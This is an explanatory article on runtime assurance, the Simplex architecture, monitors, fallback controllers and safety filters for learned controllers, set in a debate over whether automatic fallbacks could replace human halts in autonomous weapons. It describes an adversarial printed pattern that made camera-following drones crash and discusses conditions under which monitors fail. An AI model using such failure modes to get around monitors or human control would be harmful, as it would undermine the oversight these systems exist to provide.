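# Runtime assurance and verified fallback controllers as alternatives to human halts in autonomous weapons

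## What are runtime assurance and a human halt?

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates. Engineers let a capable but unproven program run the machine, add a small program to check it, and decide in advance what will take over if a check fails. Road vehicles, aircraft and robots already use versions of this idea. A human halt is simpler. After something goes wrong, the weapon stops until a person decides what happens next. Both approaches address what an autonomous weapon should do once it has begun to behave in a way nobody expected. An autonomous weapon is one whose software can select a target and attack it without further human action.

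Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a 2026 demonstration in which a low-cost loitering munition (a drone that searches an area before it attacks) from BAE Systems Bofors detected and located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. People had set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe. The drone needed no radio link. Its software relied on a map that people had drawn, as Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

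Suppose something had gone wrong in that test. The drone has chosen its vehicle and is on its way when it swings off course towards a road outside the area on the map, and nobody can tell why. With runtime assurance, the checking program detects that the drone is about to leave its area, cuts off the targeting software and switches to a simple autopilot, which flies the drone back and circles. Once the drone is well inside the area again, the targeting software may get control back and the attack may continue. With a human halt, the drone also breaks off and circles, and for the first minute its flight path could be identical. But it then keeps circling, or lands, until a person has looked at what happened and said whether the attack may resume.

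### Controllers, states and verification

A controller turns information about a machine into commands for its motors, rudders or brakes. Sensors such as cameras, satellite-navigation receivers and gyroscopes provide information about the machine's state, which is the quantities that matter about it at a given moment. For a drone, these would include position, speed, heading and remaining battery. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial with a lead author at the US Air Force, uses the example of a car driving straight at a wall, where the state is just two numbers, the car's position and its speed. The controller reads the state and issues a command, the state changes, and the loop repeats, usually many times a second.

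Engineers also use "controller" more broadly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) includes perception, reasoning and planning in the controller, along with low-level steering. The broad sense fits an armed drone better, because the part most in doubt is probably the vision model that picks the vehicle, not the loop that keeps the drone level.

Engineers write the rules that a traditional controller follows. A learned controller instead uses a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its outputs score well on examples or in simulation. No one writes down the resulting rule, so engineers can't check it by reading it.

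That complicates verification, which establishes whether a system meets its requirements. Hobbs and colleagues express verification as the question "Did we build the system right?" and validation as "Did we build the right system?", meaning whether it meets its users' needs. A drone could pass verification against the requirement "never leave the box on the map" and still fail validation if the box contains a school.

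Engineers usually verify software by inspecting it, simulating it and testing it. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center by Slagel, White and colleagues, argues that these methods lack either rigour or feasibility, because inspectors make mistakes and testing every case takes too long. For example, Hobbs and colleagues cite civil aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is about one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to log that many hours, and any change to the software might mean starting again.

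The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in some range at once. Such proofs exist for neural networks, but they take a lot of computation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the basic obstacle. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Proving that no small change to the input can change such a network's answer is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Roughly, this is because each unit has two modes, and a proof may have to deal with every combination of modes across the network. A verifier that guarantees an answer can therefore take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster verifiers exist, but they sometimes fail to settle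 the question.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools and write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The properties in the contest are narrow. In one set of problems, the tools must determine whether changing the pixel values of a small photograph by at most one part in 255 could make a network label it differently. The team that proposed those problems had cut the networks, a type called vision transformers, down to two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify, and the reduced networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Another problem also involves changes to pixels, but uses an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters. In a task closer to a drone's job, a neural network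 steers a quadrotor and the tools must certify that its flight is stable, though only in two dimensions and with a second small network standing in for the physics.

This work has produced proofs about real networks. They show that a label survives a tiny change to a particular photograph, which is much weaker than showing that the network never mistakes a tractor for a tank. Faster computers alone would not make the stronger proof possible, because somebody would first have to write down, as a formula over pixel values, which images show a tractor.

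Learned vision can fail on inputs that its designers did not foresee. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tested this on three consumer drones that follow a person by camera, as Centrum.cz reports in *Dron sám vletí do člověka, stačí mu ukázat potištěný deštník*. The drone's software draws a box around the person and holds its distance by keeping the box the same size. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the box shrink, so the drone flew closer, as though the person were walking away. One model crashed in 60 per cent of test flights and another in 80 per cent. The third never crashed, and the researchers infer that it has internal checks which the cheaper models lack. If they are right, the checks prevented a collision but did not keep the drone at a safe distance, since it still came near enough for the researchers to catch it in a net.

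### The monitor and the fallback

Engineers use runtime assurance when they don't expect to prove that the network is safe. They treat the network as an untrusted controller and put their effort into two simpler components, a monitor and a fallback controller. The monitor selects which controller is in charge at each step. The fallback controller does little, but engineers can verify that it keeps the machine safe. When the monitor detects that the machine is getting too close to danger, it automatically switches from the untrusted controller to the fallback, which is called a reversion. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It predates the current interest in AI. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the need to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

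The names for the two controllers vary considerably between papers. Hobbs and colleagues list "advanced", "complex" and "nominal" among the terms for the untrusted controller, and "backup", "recovery" and "reversionary" among those for the fallback. The untrusted controller can also be a person, such as the pilot in the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS).

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback still has room to work. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes will save it. A monitor that waits for a violation therefore acts too late. The Simplex architecture relies on a switching rule that engineers can prove will act early enough, given a model of how the machine moves. Slagel and colleagues say that the monitor must detect improper behaviour early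 enough for the fallback to correct it, and that the fallback must be trustworthy.

If both conditions hold, safety doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works internally. Slagel and colleagues treat it as a black box in their proofs. Engineers can retrain the network or make it ten times larger without repeating the safety proof, which is much of why the method appeals to people who want to use machine learning in aircraft. NASA and the standards body ASTM have published guidance on using runtime assurance.

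The fallback can be less capable than the untrusted controller, and may only need to brake. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over permanently and complete the remaining tasks in a simpler, verified way. Both are sensible on a cargo drone, but on a weapon a reversionary controller would complete the attack, so switching to a verified controller is not necessarily cautious.

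Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance is not a complete solution. It can raise confidence in safety, but they still want some confidence in the untrusted controller to begin with. A monitor and a fallback add cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for a cyberattack, so engineers should use a simple controller where one would do the job. The monitor can also miss a real danger or intervene when there is none, an error called a nuisance activation. Pilots who experience nuisance activations may turn the system off.

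After a reversion, a runtime assurance system needs a rule for when the untrusted controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger has passed. A latched system stays with the fallback until it meets a separate release condition, which may be a fixed time, a particular position of the machine or, in their words, "having a human operator return control after assessing the problem". Runtime assurance can therefore include a person, but the method doesn't require one.

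### Halting and re-authorizing a weapon

A human halt is a stop in a weapon's operation, after an anomaly, that lasts until a person decides what happens next. A supervisor may trigger the stop, or a monitor may do so automatically. Either way, it counts as a human halt because a person decides how it ends. That person may recall the weapon, disable it, steer it by hand, or re-authorize it, which means letting it resume its engagement.

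In engineering terms, this resembles a latched system whose release condition is a person's decision, but the person has more to find out. An operator who returns control "after assessing the problem" needs to know whether the machine works. Someone who re-authorizes an attack must also find out whether the vehicle is still there, whether it is what everyone took it to be, and whether civilians have come near it while the drone was circling. That person may be right to refuse even if the drone is working perfectly.

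Re-authorization also differs from the control that people have over a weapon when nothing has gone wrong. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives the usual terms for the degrees of that control. With a human in the loop, a system can apply force only when a person authorizes it. With a human on the loop, the system selects targets and applies force without authorization, while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, there is neither authorization nor supervision. If the person does nothing, a human-in-the-loop system doesn't attack, but a human-on-the-loop system does. A broken radio link has the same effect, so the first system can't attack and the second is left without a supervisor.

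Ukraine uses both arrangements, according to The Cipher Brief. Its Avengers platform analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or more than one a minute, and people validate the targets before anyone fires. The Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones, needs no approval for each intercept, because waiting for a human decision during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows supervised weapons for time-critical defence of this kind.

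A human halt can be added to either arrangement, and it changes more in a supervised weapon, which normally carries on unless the supervisor intervenes. After an anomaly triggers the halt, the weapon stays stopped until the supervisor tells it to resume.

### Two claims about stopping

The case for replacing a human halt with a well-made automatic fallback begins with the claim that a machine can stop a weapon faster and more reliably than a person. The claim about speed is plausible. In the Swedish demonstration, the mission ended at most about two minutes after reconnaissance did, and a supervisor would have had to notice the problem, understand it and reach the drone within that time. Interceptors such as Octopus fire within fractions of a second. Reliability is harder to establish. It depends on whether the monitor detects the anomaly at all, and the umbrella experiment showed that a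 drone's sensors can be wrong about the quantity a monitor would check. It also depends on how often the monitor stops a weapon that was working properly, since a soldier under attack has more reason than most to switch off a monitor that does this often.

The opposing argument is that a human halt does more than stop the weapon. On this view, the halt exists mainly so that a person can decide whether to re-authorize the attack, and a faster stop doesn't make that decision. The disagreement depends largely on whether engineers can specify in advance, as conditions that sensors can check, everything a person should establish before re-authorizing an attack. They can do this for altitude or a boundary on a map, but it is hard to see what condition would distinguish a truck carrying soldiers from one carrying refugees.

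The person may not supply this judgement either. The Cipher Brief asks at what point validation becomes a fiction, when exhausted analysts "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can no longer re-evaluate. Someone who re-authorizes every halted weapon within two seconds adds little but delay. The second claim therefore holds only if there is a decision that machines cannot make and people actually make it with a drone circling and a battle going on.

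## How does the Simplex architecture keep an untrusted controller safe?

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds. Factories had a similar need. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a better way to run a production process and showed in a pilot plant that it worked. The factory never adopted it. The change to the control logic was small, but the technician who wrote the original program had left, the last attempt to modify it had brought the whole process down, and the line manager didn't want another attempt. According to the paper, many defence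 systems kept outdated computers for similar reasons.

The standard protection against computer failure was to run the same software on several computers and use the output that the majority agreed on. This helps when a computer breaks, but not when the software has a bug, because every copy has the same bug. It also makes upgrades harder, a problem Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

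Sha and colleagues solved this by no longer requiring identical outputs. They call two controllers analytically redundant if both satisfy the same requirements, even when they issue different commands. An airliner's oxygen masks are analytically redundant to its pressurized air, since either will keep the passengers alive. A simple, well-tested controller can therefore stand in for a complicated new one without imitating it, and engineers can judge the new one by its effect on the plant (the machine or process under control) without looking inside it. The institute demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and introduce any bug they liked. According to the report, they could improve the pendulum's performance but not degrade it.

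*Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1996) extended the argument to commercial components, which are cheap but have bugs and are upgraded on the vendor's schedule. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a process that semiconductor factories use to deposit thin films. *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions* (Ferreira and Krogh, 1998) used neural networks to estimate where each controller would be stable, and used those estimates to choose between controllers. The networks were therefore part of the monitor, whereas engineers today mostly want a monitor to guard against a neural network controller.

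Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, made the case in general terms. Sha questioned many engineers' belief that writing software in several different ways makes it robust, and examined how a program's reliability depends on its complexity and on the resources available to develop it. Teaching slides from the University of Illinois illustrate the alternative with Joe, a student who has to write a sorting program. He knows bubble sort, which is slow, and has a 50 per cent chance of getting the faster quick sort right. A correct program earns an A if it is fast and a B if it is slow, and an incorrect one earns an F. Joe should run quick sort, check the result, and use bubble sort if the result is wrong. If his check is reliable, he gets an A half the time and a B the other half, and he can't fail. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for which Sha chaired the committee, similarly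 treats Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

When quick sort fails, Joe can start again from the original list, but a drone can't undo crossing a boundary. Engineers therefore need to know exactly how early the monitor must act.

### Safe states and recoverable states

Take a drone that flies straight towards a boundary at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s². Its state consists of two numbers, its distance *d* from the boundary and its speed *v* towards it. The safety property is that it never crosses, so the safe set contains every state with *d* ≥ 0. In general, engineers express a safety property as one or more functions φᵢ of the state *x* that must never become negative:

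S = { *x* : φᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *i* }

For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, an example from Hobbs and colleagues, φ would be the distance between them minus 30.

The safe set includes a drone that is one metre from the boundary and still doing 20 m/s, which is why engineers need the recoverable set as well:

R = { *x* : starting from *x*, the fallback controller keeps the system in S from then on, whatever disturbances the model allows }

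If the fallback controller brakes as hard as it can, the drone needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, where *a* is the braking limit. From 20 m/s that is 400/8, or 50 metres. The recoverable set therefore contains the states with *d* ≥ *v*²/8. It is always part of the safe set, but a gentler fallback would make it smaller. Braking at 2 m/s², for example, the drone would need 100 metres to stop from the same speed. The viability kernel is the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve, and for this drone full braking achieves it.

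Papers also differ in what they call the "safe set". Hobbs and colleagues call S the constraint set and use "safe set" for sets like R, so a claim about the safe set that is true in one paper can be false in another.

### The switching rule

The monitor checks the drone at intervals, and between checks the untrusted controller can do anything the motors allow. A drone that is recoverable at one check could therefore be unrecoverable by the next. To prevent this, the untrusted controller keeps control for the next period only if every state the drone could reach in that period lies in the recoverable set. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once.

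Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 s. The worst thing the untrusted controller can do in that time is accelerate towards the boundary at 4 m/s². The drone would then travel 2.02 metres and reach 20.4 m/s, and it would need another 52.02 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore revert if the drone is less than about 54 metres out. For a period *T*, the distance is

*D* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*a*) = *v*²/(2*a*) + 2*vT* + *aT*²

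The first term on the right is the 50 metres the drone would need to stop if it braked immediately, and the other two are the extra distance added by waiting. At 20 m/s the drone covers about 2 metres in a tenth of a second, but the monitor has to allow about 4 because the drone could speed up in that time and would then need more distance to stop.

A drone 54.1 metres from the boundary passes the check. If it then accelerates towards the boundary as hard as it can, it is 52.08 metres away at the next check and needs 52.02 metres to stop, so the fallback stops it 6 centimetres short. A monitor that checked only the present state would pass a drone at 50.5 metres, since it needs only 50 metres to stop. After a tenth of a second of the same acceleration, the drone would be 48.48 metres away and need 52.02 metres to stop, so it would cross the boundary by about 3.5 metres.

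Delay gets expensive quickly. The table gives the distance the drone needs from 20 m/s if it accelerates until the intervention comes.

| Case | Travelled before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 0.1 s | 2.02 m | 52.02 m | 54.04 m |
| Check every 0.1 s, wind pushing towards the boundary at up to 1 m/s² | 2.03 m | 70.04 m | 72.07 m |
| Check every 1 s | 22 m | 72 m | 94 m |
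| Intervention after 3 s | 78 m | 128 m | 206 m |

If the intervention comes after 3 seconds, perhaps because a supervisor has to notice the problem and press a button, a drone that was 54 metres inside the boundary will cross it after 2.2 seconds and stop about 152 metres beyond it. A supervisor who reliably took 3 seconds could still keep the drone inside by intervening whenever it came within 206 metres of the boundary at that speed. For a boundary on a map, the monitor's speed therefore saves about 150 metres of usable airspace, which may matter a great deal in a small area but hardly at all in a large one.

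The 54-metre figure allows for any command the motors can carry out. Hobbs and colleagues describe a less cautious version, in which the monitor computes the next state from the command the untrusted controller has just issued and accepts the command if that state is recoverable. If the drone is holding its speed, this monitor can wait until 52 metres. It has to check every command before it reaches the motors, and the command has to stay fixed until the next check.

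In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues describe a test that requires every state the system could reach during the period to be safe, and every state it could be in at the end to be recoverable. This is slightly more permissive than requiring recoverability throughout the period, but it doesn't reduce safety because the monitor can't hand over control partway through.

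### Why the rule keeps the system safe

A proof by induction shows that the system is in the recoverable set at every check and in the safe set at all times between checks.

Assume the system is in R at the first check, and suppose it is still in R at check *k*, in state *x*ₖ. If the monitor's test passes, the untrusted controller stays in control, and every state the system can reach by the next check is in R. So the state at the next check, *x*ₖ₊₁, is in R, and the system stays in S between the two checks because R is part of S.

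If the test fails, the fallback takes over from *x*ₖ and, by the definition of R, keeps the system in S from then on. The state *x*ₖ₊₁ must also lie in R. Otherwise some disturbance could push the system out of S from *x*ₖ₊₁ even under the fallback, and *x*ₖ would not have been recoverable. So the system is in R at check *k* + 1 whether the test passes or fails, and by the same reasoning it is in R at every later check.

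The argument depends on nothing about the untrusted controller except the limits on what the motors can do. It therefore holds whether the controller is a neural network with a billion parameters, a program full of bugs, or an audience member trying to knock over a pendulum.

Slagel, White and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, using PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof. Their version replaces the recoverable set with a switch condition. To apply it to a particular machine, engineers must prove that the system starts in a safe state where either the monitor's condition or the switch condition is true. They must also prove that the untrusted controller stays safe while monitored, and that the switch condition holds whenever the monitor's condition fails. Finally, they must prove that the fallback, starting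 from any state that meets the switch condition, keeps the system safe for as long as it runs. The general result then implies that the whole system is safe.

Slagel and colleagues tried this on a vehicle accelerating towards a wall, assuming only that the untrusted controller's acceleration had an upper limit. They report that working on the proof led them to the maximum time between samples. This seems to me a good reason to do the proof formally, since it is easy to forget to allow for the sampling period, and tests would rarely reveal the mistake.

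### What the proof assumes

The guarantee is only as good as its premises. For the drone, they are as follows.

1. The drone starts in the recoverable set. If someone turns the monitor on when the drone is 40 metres out at 20 m/s, no switching rule will help.
2. The model of the drone is right, so the brakes really deliver 4 m/s², including with a full load and a weak battery. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, and that the original Simplex design may not work for the damaged machine.
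3. Disturbances stay within a known bound. Engineers can allow for wind of up to 1 m/s² by reverting at 72 metres, but a stronger gust voids the guarantee.
4. The monitor's estimate of the state is correct, or its error has a known bound. If the position may be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor must revert at 59 metres instead of 54.
5. The monitor runs on time, and the switch takes effect when the monitor orders it.
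6. The fallback and the monitor contain no errors of their own, and the untrusted software can't interfere with them.

Later experience with automatic fallbacks shows how each of these can fail. The last two are partly a matter of computer design, and the 1995 report already dealt with them. Sha and colleagues put the safety controller between the application programs and the rest of the system, so it could cut those programs off. Each subsystem normally had its own memory area. The safety controller could also have priority on the processor, so a runaway program couldn't use up the time the safety controller needed.

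To handle failures of the computer itself, the Simplex design used three computers, with one controlling the plant and the other two monitoring it. If the majority found that the controlling computer had broken the rules, they replaced it within two sampling periods. Sha and colleagues state that this tolerates even malicious interference, as long as it is confined to one of the three machines. A delay of two 0.1 s periods would raise the drone's reversion distance from 54 metres to about 62.

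A real machine also has more than one controller. Phan and colleagues studied a small ground rover with one controller that picks destinations and another that steers, each with its own fallback. When the battery was low, the fallback for picking destinations sent the rover back to the last power station so that it would never run out of power. This worked only if the trip back used no more energy than the trip out, and only the steering fallback guaranteed that. So when one controller switched to its fallback, the other had to switch too. An armed drone also has separate software for choosing a target and for flying, and a proof about each part would not be enough to show that the whole drone is safe.

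### Computing the recoverable set

Engineers can use school physics to calculate the recoverable set for a drone moving in a straight line. An aircraft free to move and turn in three dimensions has at least twelve state variables, and there is usually no simple formula for its recoverable set. Engineers can instead compute a set in advance and store it, or predict the fallback controller's behaviour during flight.

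To identify recoverable states in advance, designers often look for a Lyapunov function. This function, *V*, assigns a number to each state, a little like energy, and falls whenever the fallback is in control. If *V* ≤ 1 when the fallback takes over, the system therefore stays in the region where *V* ≤ 1. If that whole region lies in the safe set, every state in it is recoverable.

Suppose the system under the fallback obeys a linear equation, d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, where *A* is a known matrix. Engineers can then try *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a matrix they have to find. The region *V* ≤ 1 is an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. *V* is positive away from the origin and falls over time if

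*P* ≻ 0 and *A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* ≺ 0,

where the symbols mean that the matrix on the left is positive definite or negative definite. These are linear matrix inequalities, because the unknown entries of *P* enter them only linearly. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. Engineers add conditions that keep the ellipsoid inside the safe set and the fallback's commands within the limits of the motors, and ask for the largest ellipsoid that meets them all.

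Hobbs and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The state is a position *x*₁ and a speed *x*₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1, so the safe set is a square. The fallback acts like a spring with a damper and applies the acceleration −*x*₁ − *x*₂. They use

*V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂².

Its rate of change is −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is negative everywhere except at the centre. The ellipse *V* ≤ 1 fits inside the square and covers about 69 per cent of it.

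The ellipse leaves out some states that are dangerous and some that are recoverable. In the corner where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, the system is at the edge of the square and moving outwards. In the corner where *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is −1, it is moving inwards, and the fallback would keep it in the square. *V* is 2.1 there, so a monitor using the ellipse would revert unnecessarily. An ellipsoid is conservative in this way because its shape rarely matches the true recoverable set. This causes more nuisance activations, but the monitor needs only a few multiplications per check. *Constrained Control using Convex Optimization* reduces this conservatism with a set of nested ellipsoids and includes an application to the F/A-18 fighter.

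The monitor can instead compute reachability online, while the machine is running. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor starts from the state the system would reach next under the untrusted controller's command and simulates the fallback from there for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the command if the simulated path stays in the safe set and ends in a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe indefinitely, such as a hover or a circle that a fixed-wing aircraft can keep flying. If the path touches the safe set's boundary or doesn't reach that region in time, the monitor switches to the fallback. Because the monitor tests each recovery path before relying on it, some designs allow an unverified fallback.

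Online prediction works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, since engineers don't have to recompute a whole set when an obstacle moves. But a single simulated path covers only one possible future, so when the model is uncertain, engineers need a reach tube, a region guaranteed to contain every path the disturbances could produce. The tube widens as the prediction gets longer. A simulation that checks the path only at separate instants could also miss a brief violation between them, unless engineers bound how far the machine can stray between checks.

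The two approaches can also be combined, since a larger region computed in advance allows a shorter online prediction. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines them on an inverted pendulum whose motor has limited strength. The resulting region is more than twice as large as the one from the earlier method, so the untrusted controller could stay in charge more often. The computation also ran in real time on ARM and AVR chips, which are common in small devices. A pendulum has only a few state variables, though, and the computation needed for reachability generally grows steeply with their number.

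### Adjusting a command instead of switching

A Simplex monitor either accepts the untrusted controller's command or replaces it. A safety filter changes the command, by as little as it can. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual form, in which a computer solves a small optimization problem at every step:

choose *u* to minimize ‖*u* − *u*_des‖², subject to the safety constraints on *u*,

where *u*_des is the command that the untrusted controller wanted. If that command meets the constraints, it goes through unchanged.

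The constraints often come from a control barrier function, a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the region the filter protects and zero on its edge. A common constraint is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*, where γ is a positive number the engineers choose. This allows *h* to fall, but limits it to slower rates as it nears zero, so *h* never becomes negative.

For the drone, a natural choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/8, the distance to spare if it braked now. Working through the derivative gives a limit on the acceleration *u* towards the boundary:

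*u* ≤ 4(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

If γ is 1 per second and the drone is flying at 20 m/s, the acceleration limit at 90 metres is 4 m/s², so the untrusted controller can do as it likes. At 70 metres the limit is zero, and the drone may hold its speed but not increase it. At 60 metres it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 50 metres it must brake as hard as it can. The Simplex monitor would have done nothing until about 54 metres and then applied full braking, so the filter intervenes earlier but more gently. With γ at 10, the filter would also start at about 54 metres and would be nearly as abrupt as the monitor. These figures assume that the filter acts continuously. One that updated every 0.1 s would need an extra margin, as the switching rule does.

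A switching system can chatter, or flip rapidly between the two controllers at the edge of the region, if the monitor gives control back as soon as the danger has passed. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out the actuators. Filters avoid the problem by acting smoothly, but they need derivatives of the model and more computation. Simplex also had a head start in certification, because ASTM based its first runtime assurance standard for unmanned aircraft on it and included filters only in a later edition.

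For a weapon, the more important difference is that a filter never takes control away from the untrusted controller. If the drone's vision model has picked the wrong vehicle and that vehicle is just outside the permitted area, a filter would stop the drone at the boundary, but the software would keep tracking the vehicle and could attack if it drove back in. A Simplex reversion takes control away from the targeting software, at least until the system switches back to it. A filter may be better for keeping a working drone inside its area, but an automatic substitute for a human halt would have to switch controllers.

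## Does runtime assurance work when the controller is learned?

The safety proof for the Simplex architecture applies to a neural network just as it does to any other program, but it guarantees only that the machine stays safe. A monitor that switched to the fallback controller at the first check and never switched back would meet that guarantee. Whether the method is useful with a learned controller depends on how often the monitor has to intervene and what happens afterwards. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulation, sometimes on small laboratory machines and occasionally in flight.

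### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the untrusted controller stayed off after a reversion until a person re-enabled it. That suits a software upgrade with a suspected bug, since engineers would want to find the bug first, but it is less suitable for a neural network, which may issue one bad command in thousands and perform well otherwise. If one bad command leaves the simple fallback in charge for the rest of the mission, there is little point in having the network.

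The simplest return switch gives control back as soon as the switching test passes again. The safety proof allows this because the monitor repeats the test at the next check, but in practice it can cause chatter between the two controllers. The drone in the earlier example can brake or accelerate at 4 m/s², and its monitor checks it every 0.1 s. Once the fallback has stopped the drone, it can pass the test just 4 centimetres from the boundary, because accelerating for a tenth of a second would still leave it room to stop. If the targeting software is still steering for a vehicle on the far side, it gets control, accelerates, and loses control at the next check. The fallback stops the drone and backs it away slightly, the test passes, and the cycle starts again. The drone never crosses the boundary, but the cycle could continue until the battery runs out.

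Engineers prevent this by making the return condition stricter than the switching test, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes two such conditions. The monitor can simulate the machine under the network's control for a fixed number of steps and return control only if no reversion occurs, or it can wait until the machine is a set distance from any state in which it would revert. Either way, the switching test must pass at the moment of return, which is all that safety requires. Phan and colleagues found that the exact simulation length or distance made little difference to how the system behaved.

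They also cite an earlier and more cautious method, which returns control only if the machine would stay safe for the next two steps whatever the controller did. Allowing for anything the controller might do makes the method more restrictive over longer periods. To guarantee the stopped drone five seconds without another reversion, the monitor would have to wait until it was 104 metres from the boundary. If the network is now going to fly somewhere else, simulating it could let the monitor return control much closer to the boundary. But simulating a network that steers by camera requires predicting what the camera will see.

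### Retraining the network after a reversion

Neural Simplex retrains the network while the fallback is in charge. The network runs in shadow mode, computing commands that the motors don't receive. A separate program simulates what each command would have done, scores it and adjusts the network's weights. A command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set gets a large penalty. The program trains the network only on the network's own commands, because training it to copy the fallback could make it perform as modestly as the fallback.

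A network that trains with a fallback may come to depend on it, unless the training also penalizes the commands that the fallback had to replace. Phan and colleagues trained some networks to balance a simulated inverted pendulum while a fallback replaced every unrecoverable command, and those networks learned only from the corrected commands. Other networks learned from their own bad commands and were penalized for them. The researchers then ran each network from 1,000 starting positions and ended a run at the first unrecoverable command. The networks trained only on corrected commands failed in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalized networks completed all 500 steps every time.

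The main experiment used a simulated ground rover, a disc 20 centimetres across that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its fallback controller brakes to a stop, picks a clear direction and moves off. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 20 centimetres to stop and must keep a further 21-centimetre margin. At that speed, the monitor therefore switches to the fallback if the network's next command would bring an obstacle within 41 centimetres. It returns control to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away.

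The monitor reverted to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs the fallback ran for about 16 seconds on average, and each tenth of a second produced one retraining update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network by itself at several stages of retraining, each time from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
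|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The network kept getting safer, although for a while it also ran out of time more often. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on places where the network had gone wrong. But the obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout, which made the task easier than driving somewhere new, and 8 failures in 1,000 runs is still far too many for a rover without a monitor.

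Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once given, so the most the fallback can do is switch off the pump. The monitor switches to the fallback if the network's next dose could push blood glucose below 4 mmol/L even with the pump off afterwards. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and the monitor switched to the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested by itself, the original network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network in none. The safety property covered only low glucose, but high glucose is also dangerous, and switching off the pump doesn't lower it.

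This kind of retraining corrects only the mistakes the monitor can detect. If the network flew a drone safely and smoothly towards the wrong vehicle, the monitor would not switch to the fallback controller, and the network would get no penalty.

### Checking a fallback that nobody has verified

Braking is easy to verify as a fallback, but F-16s on crossing paths need a more complicated one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. Its monitor always holds a sequence of commands that it has already checked.

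1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends that command into a sequence that should leave the machine safe indefinitely. A car might pull over and stop, for example, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that don't cross.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout, and would stay safe if the last command continued for ever, the monitor stores the new sequence and carries out its first command.
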